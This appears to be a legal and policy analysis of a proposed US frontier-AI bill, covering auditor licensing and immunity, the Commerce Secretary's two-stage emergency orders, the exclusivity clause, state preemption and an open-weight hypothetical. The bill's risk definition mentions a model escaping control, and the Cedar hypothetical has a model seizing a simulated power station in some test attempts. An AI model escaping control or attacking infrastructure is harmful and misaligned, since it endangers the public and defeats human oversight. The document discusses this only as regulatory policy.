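*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private auditors even if the government has its own testing center, because "the tests don't exist yet". It argues that a paid market for auditing would draw money and talent into a field that now depends on a few small organizations. This could plausibly produce more testers, but before licensing an auditor, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the auditor's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk. If nobody knows when a model has had enough testing, it is hard to see how the Under Secretary could honestly make that finding.

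The auditors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that had followed the government's rules could not be held liable. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to become auditors, but it would also remove one of the few reasons for an auditor to be strict with the company that pays it.

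The right's response to the bill was mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, supported it and called it unusually promising. When the June draft appeared, the Cato Institute said it would look more closely at the consequences for free expression. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit against a developer by filing its own case. The July bill kept a version of this power. An administration that wanted to protect a friendly company could therefore file a weak case and pursue it slowly. The state could resume its lawsuit only if a court dismissed the federal case without settling the matter.

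### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the July text gives the Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official. An order may cover the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, and may be limited to certain users or purposes. In June, such an order could have restricted Fable's hacking abilities without taking the model away from everyone.

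The danger must be an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with certain weapons, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. This definition gives officials much more guidance than "safe enough to release", though they would still have to decide how likely the harm must be.

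There are two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding, with facts and reasons |
| Time limit | 45 days at most | 90 days, renewable each time with a new finding |
| Hearing | Within the department, if the developer asks within 10 days | Only after the hearing, if the developer asked for one |
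| Review by a court | None until a final order, except for constitutional claims | Arbitrary-and-capricious review in the federal trial court in Washington |
| Who learns of it | The developer and committees of Congress | The public, apart from sensitive details |

Suppose the Secretary serves Birch with a provisional order on March 1. The Secretary must normally give Birch notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. Birch asks for a hearing on March 11. The department has until April 10 to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show Birch all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may preside, so Birch would not be arguing before a neutral outsider.

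The provisional order ends on April 15 at the latest, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order by that date. Birch could then sue, and the court would have ten days to set a schedule. Meanwhile, the final order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it.

At $200 million a month, the first 45 days would cost Birch about $300 million, and no judge would have considered whether the danger was real. A Secretary who wanted to punish Birch could then let the provisional order lapse, and the bill provides no review after that. After Lutnick's June letter, Anthropic had both models back in use, at least in part, within about five weeks, so a single provisional order could have covered the whole episode.

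Anthropic would still have been much better off under the bill than under the export law. Section 8 would have required the Secretary to describe the source of the danger in the order, disclose the evidence before the hearing, notify Congress within three days, list the conditions for lifting the order, and lift it once Anthropic met them. These requirements would have made it hard for an official to ask for better security first and later demand different political views.

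The company's main defense, that other public models could find the same flaws, would have raised a difficult legal question. Under the bill, help with a weapon is catastrophic only if the help "is not publicly available", which favors Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information applies only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The Secretary could argue that Congress did not want one company's risky release to excuse the next. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and since no official has the power to define these terms, a judge would have to choose the better reading.

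Disobeying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for willful violations. The Attorney General would have to go to court to collect the money, but a developer could not use that case to contest the validity of a final order. The bill would therefore close the route that *McLaughlin* opened for companies that miss the deadline to challenge an agency's decision.

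### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have brought an ordinary lawsuit arguing that Lutnick's letter was really an emergency order, and the export law's exemption from the APA would have been less of an obstacle.

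An official could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason. To justify restricting a model, the Commerce Secretary might cite a danger that was serious but not imminent, or the model's value to a foreign military. A judge would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one. The clause also covers actions that have the effect of limiting a model, so it might reach an official who privately asks a company to delay. But declaring a request unenforceable would do little to help a company that was afraid to refuse it.

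The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced on the same day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the Homeland Security Department's shutdown power as limited to certain emergencies, much like the Commerce Secretary's. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law may authorize such an order unless it expressly mentions section 8. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Secretary may issue one.

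The July text has no severability clause. If a court held that Congress could not limit the President in this way, it would have to decide whether Congress would have wanted the emergency power without the limit. Critics of the power would have reason to ask that the text answer this question explicitly before they vote.

### What the revision changed

Trahan's later version of the FRONTIER Act dropped the attempt to override state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The sponsors' summary named California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among its targets. By December, Hashim and colleagues report, neither the revised bill nor its two competitors would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. As recently as September,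 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws and combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies.

Conservatives who put the states first should prefer the revised bill, but those who supported a federal law mainly to spare companies from fifty sets of rules would no longer get that benefit. A developer could satisfy every federal requirement and still need to comply with a stricter law in California.

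The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three December bills because it would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the others, it would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Critics of delegation could object that, without binding standards, officials would decide how much danger is too much when they block a model. A supporter could answer that an emergency power to block a few models would have a narrower effect than a standard that binds everyone.

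### An open-weight model below the threshold

Suppose a company called Cedar trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and plans to publish its weights. Government testers find that the model takes control of a simulated power station in 15 of 40 attempts. They want to stop the release because Cedar could never recall downloaded copies.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, Cedar should win. Its model took less than half the threshold computation, so it is not a frontier model, however dangerous it may be, and the Under Secretary cannot lower the threshold to cover it. The Commerce Secretary could try issuing a provisional order anyway. Cedar might then have to wait up to 45 days for a judge to confirm that the Secretary had no such power, unless a court held that the ban on early lawsuits did not apply to an order so plainly outside the statute.

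The result could change if Cedar had built its model by fine-tuning someone else's, because the original training would count toward the threshold. The total might then exceed 10^26, and the Secretary could act if the danger was imminent. The bill also extends an emergency order to later models trained largely on a restricted model's answers. If Cedar had trained its model largely on Fable's answers after an order against Anthropic, officials might claim that the order covered Cedar's model too. But an order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so Cedar could reply that it was none of these.

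The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown power, as Lieu's office describes it, covers a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". If a court read the statute that way, the size of Cedar's training run would not matter. Cedar would have to dispute the facts, for instance by arguing that a simulated power station is easier to attack than a real one. Judges usually defer to an agency on factual questions, so the government would have a good chance of winning.

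An order given before the release would work, but a later one would achieve much less, because Cedar could shut down its own servers but not the copies on other people's computers. This creates a larger problem for open-weight developers, because nobody can meet the act's duty to keep a working off switch for a model whose weights are public. Read literally, the duty would ban publishing the weights of any covered model. Developers would have a serious argument under the major questions doctrine that Congress must say so expressly if it wants such a ban.

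Critics of agency power would prefer the FRONTIER Act's fixed number to the Kill Switch Act's flexible standard. But the number puts Cedar at a disadvantage, because the exclusivity clause protects only frontier models and Cedar's model is too small to be one. If the Commerce Secretary abandoned section 8 and sent Cedar an export-control letter before Cedar published the weights, Cedar could not invoke the clause, though a larger rival could.
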